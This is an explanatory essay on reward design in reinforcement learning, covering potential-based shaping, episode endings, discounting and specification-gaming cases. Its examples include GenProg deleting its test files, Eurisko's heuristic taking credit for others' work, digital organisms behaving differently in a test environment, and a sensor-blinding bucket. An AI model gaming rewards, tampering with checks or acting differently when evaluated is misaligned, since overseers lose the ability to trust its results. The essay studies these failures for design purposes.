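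A designer who knows the environment completely has a wider choice of rewards that keep the same optimal policies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes all of them. The designer can assign any value to each state, as long as the rewards make the originally best actions achieve that value and all other actions fall short of it. Potential-based shaping is a special case. However, to use the wider rule directly, the designer must already know which actions are best, which is what training is meant to find out.

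*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reviews several attempts to extend potential-based reward shaping. The potential can change over time and the guarantee still holds. If the potential depends on the agent's action as well as the state, the designer has to remove its effect from the learned values at the end, or the agent may choose the wrong actions. Later work showed that a method for converting any extra reward into potential-based form can alter the optimal policy. The researchers who found this proposed shrinking the shaping reward to zero during training.

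### When the episode ends

Most training episodes do end, and the agent then keeps the end term, which depends on where it finishes. Grześ gives an example with two exits. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the second has no reward and a potential of 1,000. From a state with a potential of 0, the agent receives 100 + 10γ for taking the first exit and 1,000γ for taking the second, where γ is the discount factor. To maximize its total reward, it takes the second exit whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, and discount factors in practice are nearly always higher.

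The remedy is to set the potential to 0 in the state where the episode stops, so that the last step takes back whatever potential the agent still holds. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step normally removes the potential that the previous one added, but a final state has no next step. Grześ also applies the rule to time limits. If a time limit ends the episode in an ordinary state, that state counts as final and needs a potential of 0 for that episode, though it can keep its usual potential in others. Grześ had earlier proposed withholding the extra reward on the last step, but this fails because the agent then keeps the potential of the state before the final one.

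In Klassen's example, the goal's potential of 9 does no harm, though it looks like a violation. The path has only one ending and there is no discounting, so every finished run gains the same 9. With discounting, a positive potential at the goal would be worth more the sooner the agent arrived, which could change the best policy.

With several agents, a potential in a final state can make a bad outcome stable. Grześ describes a two-step game in which two agents earn 10 if they coordinate, earn 9 if they take a safe option, and lose 10 if they fail to coordinate. Adding a large enough potential to the losing state creates a new equilibrium there, where neither agent can gain by changing its behaviour alone.

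A program that learns the potential from data won't necessarily make the final potential 0, so *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tells designers to impose this condition explicitly.

Some researchers break the rule on purpose. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) considers a task that gives a reward only at the goal. If the final potential is 0, all episodes that miss the goal have the same return, however close the agent came. The paper's method therefore keeps the potentials of final states, giving up the guarantee in exchange for faster learning.

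Safety-Gymnasium's distance reward involves a similar trade-off, since it rewards the agent according to how much closer to the goal it ends up. This seems reasonable when the potential ranks the possible endings in the same order as the task does. Grześ's example with two exits shows what can happen when the rankings differ.

### What the guarantee leaves to the designer

The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the best policies under the original reward, even those the designer doesn't want. Suppose a designer trains a NetHack agent on the game's score and adds a potential that rises with depth, hoping to draw the agent away from the early levels. If killing monsters near the surface was the best way to score before, it still is. The agent may explore the deeper levels sooner, but by the end of the episode it loses the added reward it gained for descending. To stop it from staying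 near the surface, the designer has to change what the score rewards.

The theorem also does not cover how fast the agent learns. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that a potential acts as a first guess at how valuable each state is. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, stores an estimate of the value of each action in each state and adjusts it after every step. The paper compares two such learners that go through the same experiences. One receives the shaping reward. The other receives no shaping reward but starts with Φ(s) added to all its estimates for each state s. Both make identical adjustments at every step. Because Φ(s) raises the estimates for all actions in a state equally, both learners also choose their actions with the same probabilities under the usual selection rules.

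The ideal potential for each state would be its true optimal value. Klassen notes that every state in the shaped task would then have an optimal value of 0, which would make learning easy. Designers don't know the true values, but they can often estimate them. In one experiment, Ng and colleagues used a grid on which each step earns a reward of -1 and a move succeeds 80 per cent of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. Their potential was minus the number of steps to the goal, divided by 0.8 to allow for failed moves.

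A poorly chosen potential can slow learning more than using none at all. Wiewiora warns that a learner whose estimates start too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions just to find the goal. If the estimates start too high and actions have predictable results, the time is only polynomial. Parr considers the damage from a bad potential limited because the optimal policy is unchanged, but the training budget may run out before the learner finds that policy.

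On larger problems, the main benefit may not be faster learning. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid robot to run at commanded speeds. They added rewards for keeping the torso upright, holding the body at a height of 0.60 metres and keeping the leg joints in line. In one version the robot earned these rewards at every step, and in another it earned only the change in them from one step to the next.

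The potential-based version learned only slightly faster, but its results were more consistent. Across ten training runs, the variance of its return was 0.946, against 1.905 with direct rewards and 2.025 with no shaping. It was also much less sensitive to the weight of each shaping reward, which Jeon and colleagues varied from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. With direct rewards, a heavy weight made the robot satisfy the shaping terms at the expense of running. The reward for staying upright was especially harmful, since a running body naturally leans and sways. Even at the tuned weights, the direct version held its body at 0.596 metres, close to the suggested height, while the potential-based version settled at 0.639.

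Jeon and colleagues left γ out of the shaping reward because training was unstable with it. Including γ can also turn a reward for improvement into a penalty. At γ = 0.99, a step that raises the potential from 100 to 101 earns 0.99 × 101 − 100 = −0.01. They acknowledge that leaving γ out gives up the guarantee, but the change to the reward was small. With their discount factor of 0.99, the plain difference equals a true potential-based reward plus a direct reward one hundredth the size of the potential. Even at ten times the weight, the direct part is only a tenth of the potential per step, which probably helps explain why the weights mattered so little.

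Without the shaping, the robots tended to run with their legs turned inward, and both versions of the shaping corrected this. This change is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the best possible policy. Training on a problem of this size rarely finds that policy, and shaping can influence which good but suboptimal policy it finds instead.

### A lap is also a closed cycle

In Leike and colleagues' boat race, going back and forth earns the same reward as lapping. They suggest that one way to understand this is that the reward "is not potential shaped". This diagnosis is correct for the back-and-forth loop, because a potential over the cells would give no net reward for a trip that returns the boat to the cell it left. But a lap also ends where it began, so the potential would give no net reward for lapping either.

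The table compares eight steps of each policy without discounting. Every rule includes the cost of 1 per step.

| Rule | One lap | Four trips back and forth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 for each clockwise entry to an arrow tile | 4 | 4 |
| Any potential over the eight cells, instead of the arrow reward | −8 | −8 |
| Any potential over the eight cells, added to the arrow reward | 4 | 4 |
| 3 for each clockwise entry, −3 for backing out | 4 | −8 |

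Replacing the arrow reward with a potential would stop rewarding the loop, but it would also remove any reason to race. A boat that pushed against a wall for eight steps would score the same as one that completed a lap. Adding a potential to the existing reward would, by the theorem, leave the tie between looping and racing in place.

The rule in the last row separates the two policies because it adds reward for clockwise movement and subtracts it for counterclockwise movement. No potential over the eight cells can produce this rule. A clockwise lap would have to raise the potential by 12, but the boat ends the lap in the cell where it started, and each cell can have only one potential.

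Without discounting, a step forward and a step back add up to 0 under the signed rule, as they would under a true potential. The totals differ only over a full circuit, so short stretches of the track would not reveal the difference. The block in the middle of the boat's track is like a hole in a region in ordinary vector calculus. Jenner and colleagues point out that a field on a region with a hole can pass every local test for having a potential and still lack one.

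The designer can remove the ambiguity by including the net number of laps in the state, so that the same cell after one lap is a different state and can have a higher potential. The signed rule is then the difference of a potential that rises by 12 per lap. The toy car's state similarly includes how far the car has come since the start. Ng and colleagues enlarged the state in this way for a grid where the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, so that the potential could depend on the number collected. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lets the potential depend on the whole history of states, and the guarantee still holds.

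A lap count must be able to fall as well as rise. If it rose each time the boat crossed the starting line clockwise and never fell, the boat could raise it repeatedly by crossing the line, backing up and crossing again. This would bring back the original loop at a single point on the track. If the count falls by one whenever the boat crosses the line in reverse, repeating this loop no longer raises the count.

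Even with a lap count in the state, strict potential-based shaping can't make the boat race. Suppose the original reward is only a penalty of 1 per step. Under Grześ's rule, the potential is 0 when the episode stops, so the last step takes back everything the boat has earned for its laps. The boat therefore finishes a 100-step episode with −100 whether or not it completes any laps. In an endless episode, the γ in the formula means that shaping subtracts more at each step as the boat's potential grows, and the extra reward for lapping forever adds up to zero. The theorem guarantees this, because the step penalty alone makes all ways of spending 100 steps equally good, and shaping keeps them equally good.

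The reward for laps must therefore be part of the task reward, and the boat must keep it when the episode ends, as it does under the signed rule. Leike and colleagues judged the boats by a hidden measure, which is a signed count of the same kind.

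## Time costs, endings and discounting

Even when the reward rule stays the same, the best policy can change with the way the designer counts time. Suppose an agent can reach a goal on its tenth step, which earns 100 and ends the episode. It can also walk round a four-step loop, which earns 2 on the last step and brings it back to the start. With a discount factor of γ, the two plans are worth:

Goal: 100γ⁹

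Endless loop: 2γ³ + 2γ⁷ + 2γ¹¹ + … = 2γ³/(1 − γ⁴)

At γ = 0.99, the goal is worth about 91 and the loop about 49, so the optimal policy is to go to the goal. At γ = 0.999, the goal is worth about 99 and the loop about 499, so the optimal policy is to circle forever. The two are worth the same at a γ near 0.995.

Each lap delays the goal by four steps. At γ = 0.99, the delay takes about 3.6 off the value of the goal and the lap adds only 1.9, so the lap isn't worth taking. At γ = 0.999, the delay takes off only 0.4 and the lap adds 2, so the lap is worth taking. The agent then returns to the start and faces the same choice, so it keeps taking laps and never reaches the goal.

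Very heavy discounting, with γ below about 0.53, also makes the loop worth more than the goal, because the loop's first reward comes six steps before the goal's.

A designer who tests this reward at γ = 0.99 will see the agent go to the goal, and may discover the loop only after raising γ for a longer task. Designers often choose γ to help the algorithm learn, not to describe what they want. Knox and colleagues compare driving rewards without discounting, which they say is generally considered correct for episodic tasks, but nearly all the papers they reviewed used discounting in training.

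### Looping until the last moment

Without discounting but with a fixed horizon, the agent can collect reward from the loop and still reach the goal. In 100 steps, it can walk 22 laps for a reward of 44 and then go to the goal.

| How the designer counts time | Straight to the goal | Looping throughout | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99, no horizon | 91 | 49 | go straight to the goal |
| γ = 0.999, no horizon | 99 | 499 | loop forever |
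| No discounting, 100 steps | 100 | 50 | 22 laps, then the goal, for 144 |
| No discounting, 1,000 steps | 100 | 500 | 247 laps, then the goal, for 594 |

In the last row, the agent spends 988 of its 1,000 steps on the loop but still reaches the goal in every episode. This is similar to a StarCraft team that delays its win to keep shooting down enemy shields.

To follow this plan, the agent has to know how much time is left. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) illustrate this in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* with a two-state problem. In the starting state, the agent can wait for no reward or jump to the other state for a reward of 1. It can't leave the other state, and every further step there gives a reward of −1. The best plan is to wait until the final step and then jump. An agent that doesn't know how much time is left can't tell when to jump, so its best fixed choice in the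 starting state is to always wait.

Pardo and colleagues found similar last-moment behavior in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. When the agent received the remaining time as an input, it learned to leap forward and fall just before the episode ended, which they call a "photo finish". This is a good policy if the task is to travel as far as possible in a fixed time, but a bad one if the designer wants the robot to keep hopping and is using short episodes only to vary its experience.

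In that second case, the remedy is to stop treating the time limit as a real ending. Many algorithms learn by estimating the value of each state. When the robot falls, no more reward can follow, so the algorithm counts only the last reward. When time runs out, Pardo and colleagues add the estimated value of the state the robot has reached, as if the episode would continue. An agent trained this way in episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

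They also compared three ways of handling the same time limit on a small grid, using the same rewards for each. The reward was 50 for reaching a goal in one corner, 20 for reaching a goal in the opposite corner, -1 for each move and 0 for standing still. The episode stopped after three steps. An ordinary learner, which was not given the remaining time and treated the time limit as a real ending, always headed for the nearest goal, even when it could not get there in time. A learner that was given the remaining time headed for the nearest goal if it had enough time and otherwise stood still. A learner that treated the time limit as an interruption headed for the goal worth 50.

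### When giving up is better than trying

A designer can remove the four-step loop by penalizing the agent for each step. If the penalty is 1 per step, a lap loses 2, while going straight to the goal still earns 90. But the penalties stop when the episode ends, so any ending, including a failure, now spares the agent further penalties.

Suppose a pit lies two steps from the start, and falling in ends the episode with no extra penalty. An agent that knows the way to the goal earns 90 by going there and loses 2 by falling into the pit. An untrained agent that wanders for 100 steps and finds the goal in one episode out of a hundred loses about 99 on average, so it does much better by falling into the pit.

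More generally, let c be the cost of each step and R the reward for success. Suppose an honest attempt takes T steps on average and succeeds with probability p, and an unsuccessful attempt costs only the time it takes. Failing on purpose takes k steps and brings a penalty f. Without discounting, trying is worth pR − cT and failing on purpose is worth −f − ck. Failing on purpose is therefore better when:

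c(T − k) > pR + f

The left side is the time cost the agent saves. The right side is the reward it could have expected plus the penalty for failing.

*The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, a ChinAI newsletter issue based on a translated Chinese article, describes a wolf in a Chinese research game that learned to fail in this way. The wolf earned 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 for running into a rock, and lost 0.1 for each second it took. After 20,000 rounds of training, it was getting worse at catching sheep and had learned to end its life by running into a rock.

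With those numbers, a wolf that has no chance of catching a sheep should hit a rock if doing so saves more than 10 seconds. A wolf that is certain to catch one should do so only if it saves more than 110 seconds. Some readers blamed the reward, while one of the designers, known as Sdust, blamed too little training. The wolf did learn to catch sheep after more training, which fits Sdust's explanation. But the reward also made the problem worse, because it gave a wolf that was still learning a reason to stop hunting, which reduced its practice at catching sheep.

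If the penalty for hitting the rock were larger than the time cost of a whole episode, hitting the rock on purpose would never be worthwhile, however bad the wolf was at hunting. But a large penalty can make an agent too cautious. Knox and colleagues discuss the worry that a self-driving system with a heavy collision penalty may correctly learn that it does not yet drive safely enough, and then settle on not moving at all. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty gradually as the driving improves.

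The incentive to stop can also arise when the designer doesn't mean to penalize time. Pardo and colleagues note that researchers commonly treat the end of an episode as a state that the agent never leaves and that gives a reward of 0 forever. The agent should then end the episode quickly if every other reward is negative, because 0 is the best reward available, and delay the end as long as it can if every other reward is positive. Adding the same constant to every reward can therefore change the best policy, unless all episodes have the same length.

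*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, tests for a built-in bias towards stopping in a three-state environment. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter the third and end the episode. In one version every step gives a reward of 1, so the agent should never leave. In the other every step gives −1, so it should leave at once. An algorithm biased towards stopping scores well on the second version without learning anything about the task.

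Such a bias is a known problem in imitation learning, which trains an agent to copy an expert's demonstrations. In one common method, a program called a discriminator scores each action between 0 and 1 for how closely it resembles the expert's. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) examines the case where the reward is the logarithm of this score. The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so even an agent that copies the expert well receives a negative reward at every step. The agent may therefore end the episode without completing the task if that is faster.

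### Dying to play a level again

In the Atari game Road Runner, the player controls a bird that earns points by eating seed and knocking out the coyote that chases it. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes a "Score Exploit" that learning agents were already known to find. The agent lets itself be killed on Level 1 at a precise moment so that it repeats part of the level. It earns more points there than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master.

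Road Runner's exploit doesn't depend on a time cost, and the death doesn't end the game, although people often retell it as an agent that dies to avoid the next level. It is closer to the loops in CoastRunners. Dying returns the agent to the start of the loop, and the number of lives limits how often it can do this. Saunders and colleagues call the exploit a local optimum, meaning that small changes to the policy lower the score even though a very different policy would do better. An agent that mastered Level 2 would gain less by dying.

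The exploit works only if points scored after a death count towards the same return. The researchers ended their Space Invaders agent's learning episode whenever it lost a life, even though the game continued. Under that rule, a Road Runner agent would gain nothing by dying on purpose, because it would get no credit for the points it earned by replaying Level 1.

Saunders and colleagues tried two other ways of preventing deaths on Level 1. One was a penalty larger than the best score their agents had achieved, so that no amount of replaying could make up for it. Deaths became much rarer but did not appear to be falling towards zero. A similar penalty in Pong also failed to stop a forbidden move completely, and their tests suggested that forgetting was the cause. Once the agent had stopped making the move, it gradually lost what it had learned about the penalty and had to make the move again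 to relearn it.

The other way was to block the actions that led to a death. A person did this for the first four and a half hours, then a neural network trained on that person's decisions took over. The network blocked the usual exploit, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote, in a position that probably didn't resemble the network's training examples. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in those examples and retrained the network, and the death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. The rate for an agent with no oversight was 0.005 per frame.

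### Rewards for staying alive

Designers of walking robots often add a survival bonus, a small reward for each time step on which the robot has not fallen. The bonus removes the incentive to fall early, but it also rewards standing still.

Suppose a simulated robot earns a bonus b for each step it stays up and a further v for each step it walks. An episode lasts H steps unless the robot falls. Standing still earns bH. Walking earns (b + v)L, where L is the number of steps the robot can walk before it falls. Walking is the better policy only if:

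L > bH/(b + v)

If H is 1,000, v is 1 and the bonus is 1, walking earns more than standing only once the robot can walk for more than 500 steps. A bonus of 5 raises this threshold to about 833 steps. With no bonus, walking always earns more than standing, but the robot can also earn more than standing by throwing itself forward. A robot that can walk for the whole episode earns the most by walking, whatever the bonus, so the bonus discourages walking only while the robot is still learning.

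*Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports an experiment that fits this pattern. The researchers trained a simulated two-legged walker with survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, then tested each version without the bonus to make the scores comparable. The version trained with a bonus of 1 did much better than the others. The walker fell forward when the bonus was too small and stood still when it was too large.

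With a bonus of 1 and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the robot in the example needs to walk for only about 69 steps before walking yields a higher return than standing, instead of 500 without discounting. With discounting, rewards hundreds of steps away add almost nothing to the return, so the agent loses less by falling early. When Pardo and colleagues trained an agent without discounting, it actively stayed in place, collecting at least the bonus for staying alive. That agent also could not observe how much time was left in the episode. Pardo and colleagues attribute much of the poor learning in such cases to this missing information, because the same position can be worth a lot early in an episode and very little near the end.

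In 2013, Tom Murphy wrote a program that avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game. The program, which worked on many Nintendo games, used a short recording of a person playing to identify which numbers in the game's memory tended to go up. It then tried many sequences of button presses and kept the ones that raised those numbers. In Tetris, it stacked the pieces badly and never completed a line. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it pressed pause and never resumed.

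Pausing could help the program. In Bubble Bobble, it paused for about a thousand frames when it was in danger on its last life. While paused, it tried new sequences until it found a good one, then resumed and killed three monsters. Murphy thought a paused game probably looked like modest progress, because some of the numbers, such as the position in the music, kept going up. In Tetris, the program had no good sequence to wait for, but its measure didn't penalize waiting.

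Murphy could have removed the pause button from the program's choices, but he disliked simply banning it. He could also have counted progress only while the game was running. A penalty for every frame, paused or not, would end the pause too, since the program would eventually lose more by waiting than by letting the game finish. But this penalty would bring back the wolf's problem, because a program that was playing badly could score better by losing quickly.

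### The humanoid without a fall cutoff

Simulations of walking robots commonly end the episode when the robot's torso drops below a set height. Dharna and colleagues explain that this saves computing time and makes learning easier. Without the cutoff, a robot might walk well for ten seconds, fall, and then thrash on the ground for the rest of the episode, losing reward for the energy it uses. An algorithm that scores each action by the rewards that follow would then undervalue the good steps at the start.

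The cutoff also rules out any gait that keeps the body low. Batra and colleagues, whose account Dharna and colleagues retell, removed the cutoff from a simulated humanoid to see what else the robot might do. Their algorithm searched for a variety of gaits and sorted them by the fraction of time each foot touched the ground. The humanoid fell over at once and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air, so that each foot touched the ground almost none of the time. The researchers had assumed that a value of 0 was impossible, since a walking robot has to put its feet down.

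This discovery was useful to researchers looking for variety, but a designer who wanted a robot that walked upright would have counted it as specification gaming. The measure of forward movement does not include posture, so in the usual version of the task the cutoff keeps the robot on its feet. Removing a rule that looks like a convenience for training can therefore change which task the designer has set.

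How well a cutoff works depends on the rewards used with it. A survival bonus encourages balance only if the bonus stops when the robot falls. Otherwise, a robot lying on the ground would collect the same bonus as one standing up, unless the designer checked its posture in some other way. If the rewards for each step add up to less than zero, the cutoff gives the robot a reason to fall.

### What to specify besides the reward

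A reader who has only the reward rule often can't work out which policy it favors. Knox and colleagues examined ten papers on self-driving cars and found that only one fully described the reward, the discount factor, the conditions for ending an episode and the length of a time step. They had to get the missing details of the other nine from the researchers.

The length of a time step matters because the discount factor applies once per step. In the example with the goal and the loop, suppose the designer keeps γ at 0.99 but makes each step last twice as long. The agent then reaches the goal on its fifth step and completes each lap in two steps. The goal is worth about 96 and the endless loop about 99, so the loop becomes the better plan. The designer should say whether the discount reflects a real preference for early results or only makes training easier. If it only makes training easier,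 the designer should compare the policies again without it.

The designer has to specify the number of steps in the horizon and whether the time limit is part of the task. If it is, the agent needs to see how much time is left. If it is not, the learning algorithm should treat the cutoff as an interruption.

The designer also has to list everything that ends an episode, including success. In the example, the agent puts off the goal because reaching it stops the rewards from the loop. If the goal could be collected only once and the agent then returned to the start and carried on, collecting the goal first and looping afterwards would be worth about 593 at γ = 0.999, against 499 for looping alone. The agent would therefore go to the goal before looping.

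Finally, the designer has to say what the agent receives at the end. Any shaping potential should be 0 there, and leaving out a final reward amounts to choosing 0 for everything that might have followed. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) deals with this in imitation learning by adding a state that the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves. The algorithm learns a reward for this state from the expert's episodes and the agent's own. If r is the reward on the last step and e is the learned reward for the added state, the last step is worth:

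r + γe/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99, the learned reward is multiplied by 99, so a small error in it can outweigh all the other rewards in a short episode. The researchers found that training was much less stable when they used this formula directly than when they let the algorithm build up the value step by step.

A single added state is also the same for good and bad endings. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* points out that this can hinder learning when an episode can end in several ways and only some of them complete the task. An agent that can either reach a goal or fall into a pit needs a separate final reward for each outcome.

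## Measuring the wrong quantity, or reading it in the wrong place

A designer can decide when rewards arrive, how much to penalize elapsed time and how an episode ends, and still measure the wrong thing. The designer may want a stacked brick but measure the brick's height, or want watered plants but count the plants that look wet. An agent can then raise the measurement without doing the task.

### A brick turned upside down

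In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to stack one Lego Duplo brick on another. Each episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds of simulated time. The agent learned nothing when only finished stacks earned a reward, so the researchers added shaping rewards: 0.125 per step for having the fingertips close to the first brick and 0.25 per step for holding it. A finished stack earned 1 per step. They counted the brick as held if it was at least 3 centimetres above the table, since only a brick in the gripper could be that high.

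While the researchers were designing these rewards, one agent learned to flip the brick over because the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point. Krakovna and colleagues identify this point as the brick's bottom face. They also write that the reward applied only when the arm was not touching the brick, which would make more sense for a stacking reward than for a grasping one.

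Flipping the brick lifts its bottom face from the table to the height of one brick, and stacking it on another brick of the same size lifts that face almost as high. The face is slightly higher on the flipped brick because that brick rests on its studs, whereas the studs of a lower brick fit inside the brick above. So no minimum height for the bottom face can separate the stacked brick from the flipped one by including only the stacked brick.

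Krakovna and colleagues say that a fuller definition would also compare the brick's two faces and check that the brick lines up with the one below. The table lists the conditions, plus one for bricks in motion.

| Condition | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The red brick's bottom face is well above the table | leaving the brick where it was |
| The arm is not touching the red brick | holding it in the air |
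| Its top face is above its bottom face | turning it over |
| Its bottom face lines up with the blue brick's top face | resting it on something else |
| All of this stays true for a second | tossing the brick through the right position |

A strict definition brings back the original difficulty, since an untrained agent will almost never meet all five conditions by chance. Popov and colleagues got around this without changing the reward. They took a controller that could already do the task, ran it for a random number of steps, and then let the learning agent take over, so some episodes began with the task nearly done. With these starts, every agent learned the task within a million steps from a reward given only for stacked bricks. The method needs a person or a program that can already stack bricks, and it still relies on a correct test for a stack.

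Designers can also ask people to judge the results instead of writing out conditions, but people can misjudge too. In one case, people thought a robot hand was grasping an object when it was only hovering between the object and the camera.

Another agent trained by Popov and colleagues picked up the brick but did not stack it, because it would have lost the grasping reward before it received any reward for stacking. Stacking, the intended behavior, would still have earned more in total under this measure. If ten steps pass between losing the first reward and receiving the second, the agent gives up 2.5 in reward and then gains an extra 0.75 per step, so it is ahead after four more steps. But an agent that has never finished a stack has experienced the loss without the later gain.

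A measured position also needs a reference point. Suppose a robot arm has to slide a block to a target, the program measures the block's position in the room, and the table isn't fixed to the floor. The arm can then bring the block to the target by pushing the table. If the program measured the block's position on the table instead, pushing the table would earn nothing, because the block and the table move together. The right measure depends on the purpose. If another machine will collect the block at a certain place in the room, moving the table may be a good solution.

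### Three definitions of a jump

Correcting a measure can open a new loophole. Lehman and colleagues describe how the researcher Krčah, building on Karl Sims's virtual creatures, bred creatures to jump as high as possible. The first fitness measure was the greatest height a creature's centre of gravity reached during the test. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but some produced tall towers that never moved. If a jumper's centre of gravity is halfway up its body, it reaches about 14.5 centimetres at the top of a jump. A uniform tower 30 centimetres tall scores higher by standing still, because its centre of gravity is already at 15 centimetres.

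Krčah then measured how high the creature raised the block that was lowest at the start. A tower scores almost nothing on this measure. But some creatures now scored nearly ten times as high as the earlier jumps. They were extremely tall, with a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. Each kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. When the pole is upside down, its foot is as high as the pole is long, so a body of about 70 centimetres would be enough for a tenfold improvement on a 7-centimetre jump.

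Both measures increase with the size of the body, which the search was free to change. The second also fixes its choice of block at the start of the test. Writing h(b, t) for the height of block b at time t, and b₀ for the block that starts lowest, Krčah's second measure is:

max over t of h(b₀, t)

A stricter measure takes whichever block is lowest at each moment:

max over t of [min over b of h(b, t)]

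The tower and the somersaulting pole both score close to zero on this measure as long as some part of the body rests on the ground. The measure still has a gap, because a tall creature could pull up its legs while falling and briefly leave the ground without jumping. Requiring the centre of gravity to also rise above its starting height would close that gap.

Even a better definition of height would not exclude creatures that leave the ground by exploiting a fault in the simulator. In Sims's own experiments, some creatures knocked two corners of their bodies together in a way that triggered a collision error and threw them into the air.

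Sims had also encountered this problem when breeding creatures to walk. He measured fitness as average speed over the ground in ten simulated seconds, and the search produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. A rigid body that falls flat moves its centre sideways by about half its height, so a creature 4 metres tall averages about 0.2 metres per second without taking a step. Sims kept the measure but gave each creature time to collapse before measuring its speed.

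### Tests that accept the wrong result

Some fitness measures check one property of a good result but leave out another. GenProg, a system that repairs faulty computer programs by evolutionary search, scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. A correct sorting program must return the same numbers it received, in order. When MIT Lincoln Labs evaluated GenProg on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked only the order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which counted as being in order.

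In another project, the fitness function limited each candidate's processor time to stop programs from running forever. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which used no processor time. A limit on elapsed time would have caught them, though it would also have penalized a good program on a busy computer.

The number itself can also be wrong. In 1997 Feldt used evolutionary search to design a controller for the cable that brings aircraft to a stop when they land on a carrier. A good score required low mechanical stress on the aircraft, cable and pilot. Some candidates produced a force so large that the computer could not store it, and the stored value rolled over to zero, so the worst braking earned a perfect score. Feldt became suspicious because the search had found near-perfect solutions to a hard problem almost immediately. A second measurement would have exposed the fault, since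 an aircraft can't stop quickly without a large force acting on it.

Dharna and colleagues describe a case in which the measurement was too short. Bird and Layzell used evolutionary search to configure a real circuit as an oscillator, which produces a steady wave, with a target frequency of 25,000 cycles per second. The fitness measure rewarded a strong signal, the right frequency and a steady rhythm. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The program had sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, or about 50 cycles, and the signal looked steady over that time.

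The signal also came from outside the circuit, which was acting as a radio receiver and amplifying waves from computers in the laboratory. Sampling for longer would have excluded this particular signal, but a circuit that picked up a steady broadcast would still have passed. To rule that out, the researchers would have had to shield the circuit or repeat the test with the other machines off.

### Scores that a candidate can change

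GenProg's fitness function compared each program's output with the ideal output, which was stored in text files. GenProg also produced a candidate that deleted these files when it ran. With the files missing, the test function gave a perfect score to that candidate and all the others, so the score could no longer guide the search.

Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s, had a similar weakness. Douglas Lenat built it at Stanford University to discover new concepts and heuristics, or rules of thumb, by modifying and combining old ones. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes each concept as a box with slots for information about it. The Worth slot held a value of up to 1,000, which Eurisko adjusted with experience. In a game about designing space fleets, for example, the Worth of energy guns fell from 500 to 100 after armor easily stopped them in simulated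 battles. Another slot, My Creator, recorded the person or heuristic that had produced the concept.

Heuristics were stored the same way, each with its own Worth and creator. Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983) that these records let heuristics look for patterns, for instance in everything one person had entered.

During one run, Lenat noticed that the Worth of a newly discovered heuristic kept rising. The heuristic did nothing useful. It found the concepts with the highest Worth and wrote its own name in their My Creator slots. Eurisko apparently raised a heuristic's Worth when its creations proved valuable, so the heuristic gained credit for other heuristics' work. A rule against heuristics raising the number in their own Worth slots would not have stopped it, because it did not edit that slot.

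Lenat could have closed the loophole by letting only the procedure that creates a concept record the concept's creator, and only once. This would have gone against the design, which let Eurisko alter almost every part of itself. Eurisko could even modify the code that controlled its main loop, but Lenat reported that such changes had "always resulted in bugs".

A measurement can also fail because the program takes it somewhere other than where the behavior matters. Ofria, another researcher in Lehman and colleagues' collection, studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate. Organisms that performed certain tasks could copy themselves faster. Ofria wanted to block mutations that increased the copying rate, so the system paused after each mutation, measured the mutant in a separate test environment, and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent.

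Copying rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. This helped, but some organisms evolved to perform the rate-raising tasks only some of the time. A mutant that did so half the time had an even chance of passing the test. Ten separate tests would have cut that chance to about one in a thousand, but a large population produces thousands of mutants. Ofria finally dropped the separate test, followed each line of descent in the main environment, and removed any organism as soon as it would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

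### A bucket over the head

In reinforcement learning, the reward often depends on the same observations that the agent receives. An observation o depends both on the world and on the sensor:

o = f(x, c)

Here x is the part of the world the designer cares about, and c is the condition of the sensor. If the reward depends only on o and the agent can change c, the agent may be able to get more reward without changing x.

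Leike and colleagues built a small grid in which an agent waters tomato plants by walking over them. At each step, every watered plant has a 3 per cent chance of drying out. The reward is the number of plants that look watered, while a hidden performance measure counts the plants that are actually watered. One cell contains a bucket, and an agent that enters it sees every plant as watered.

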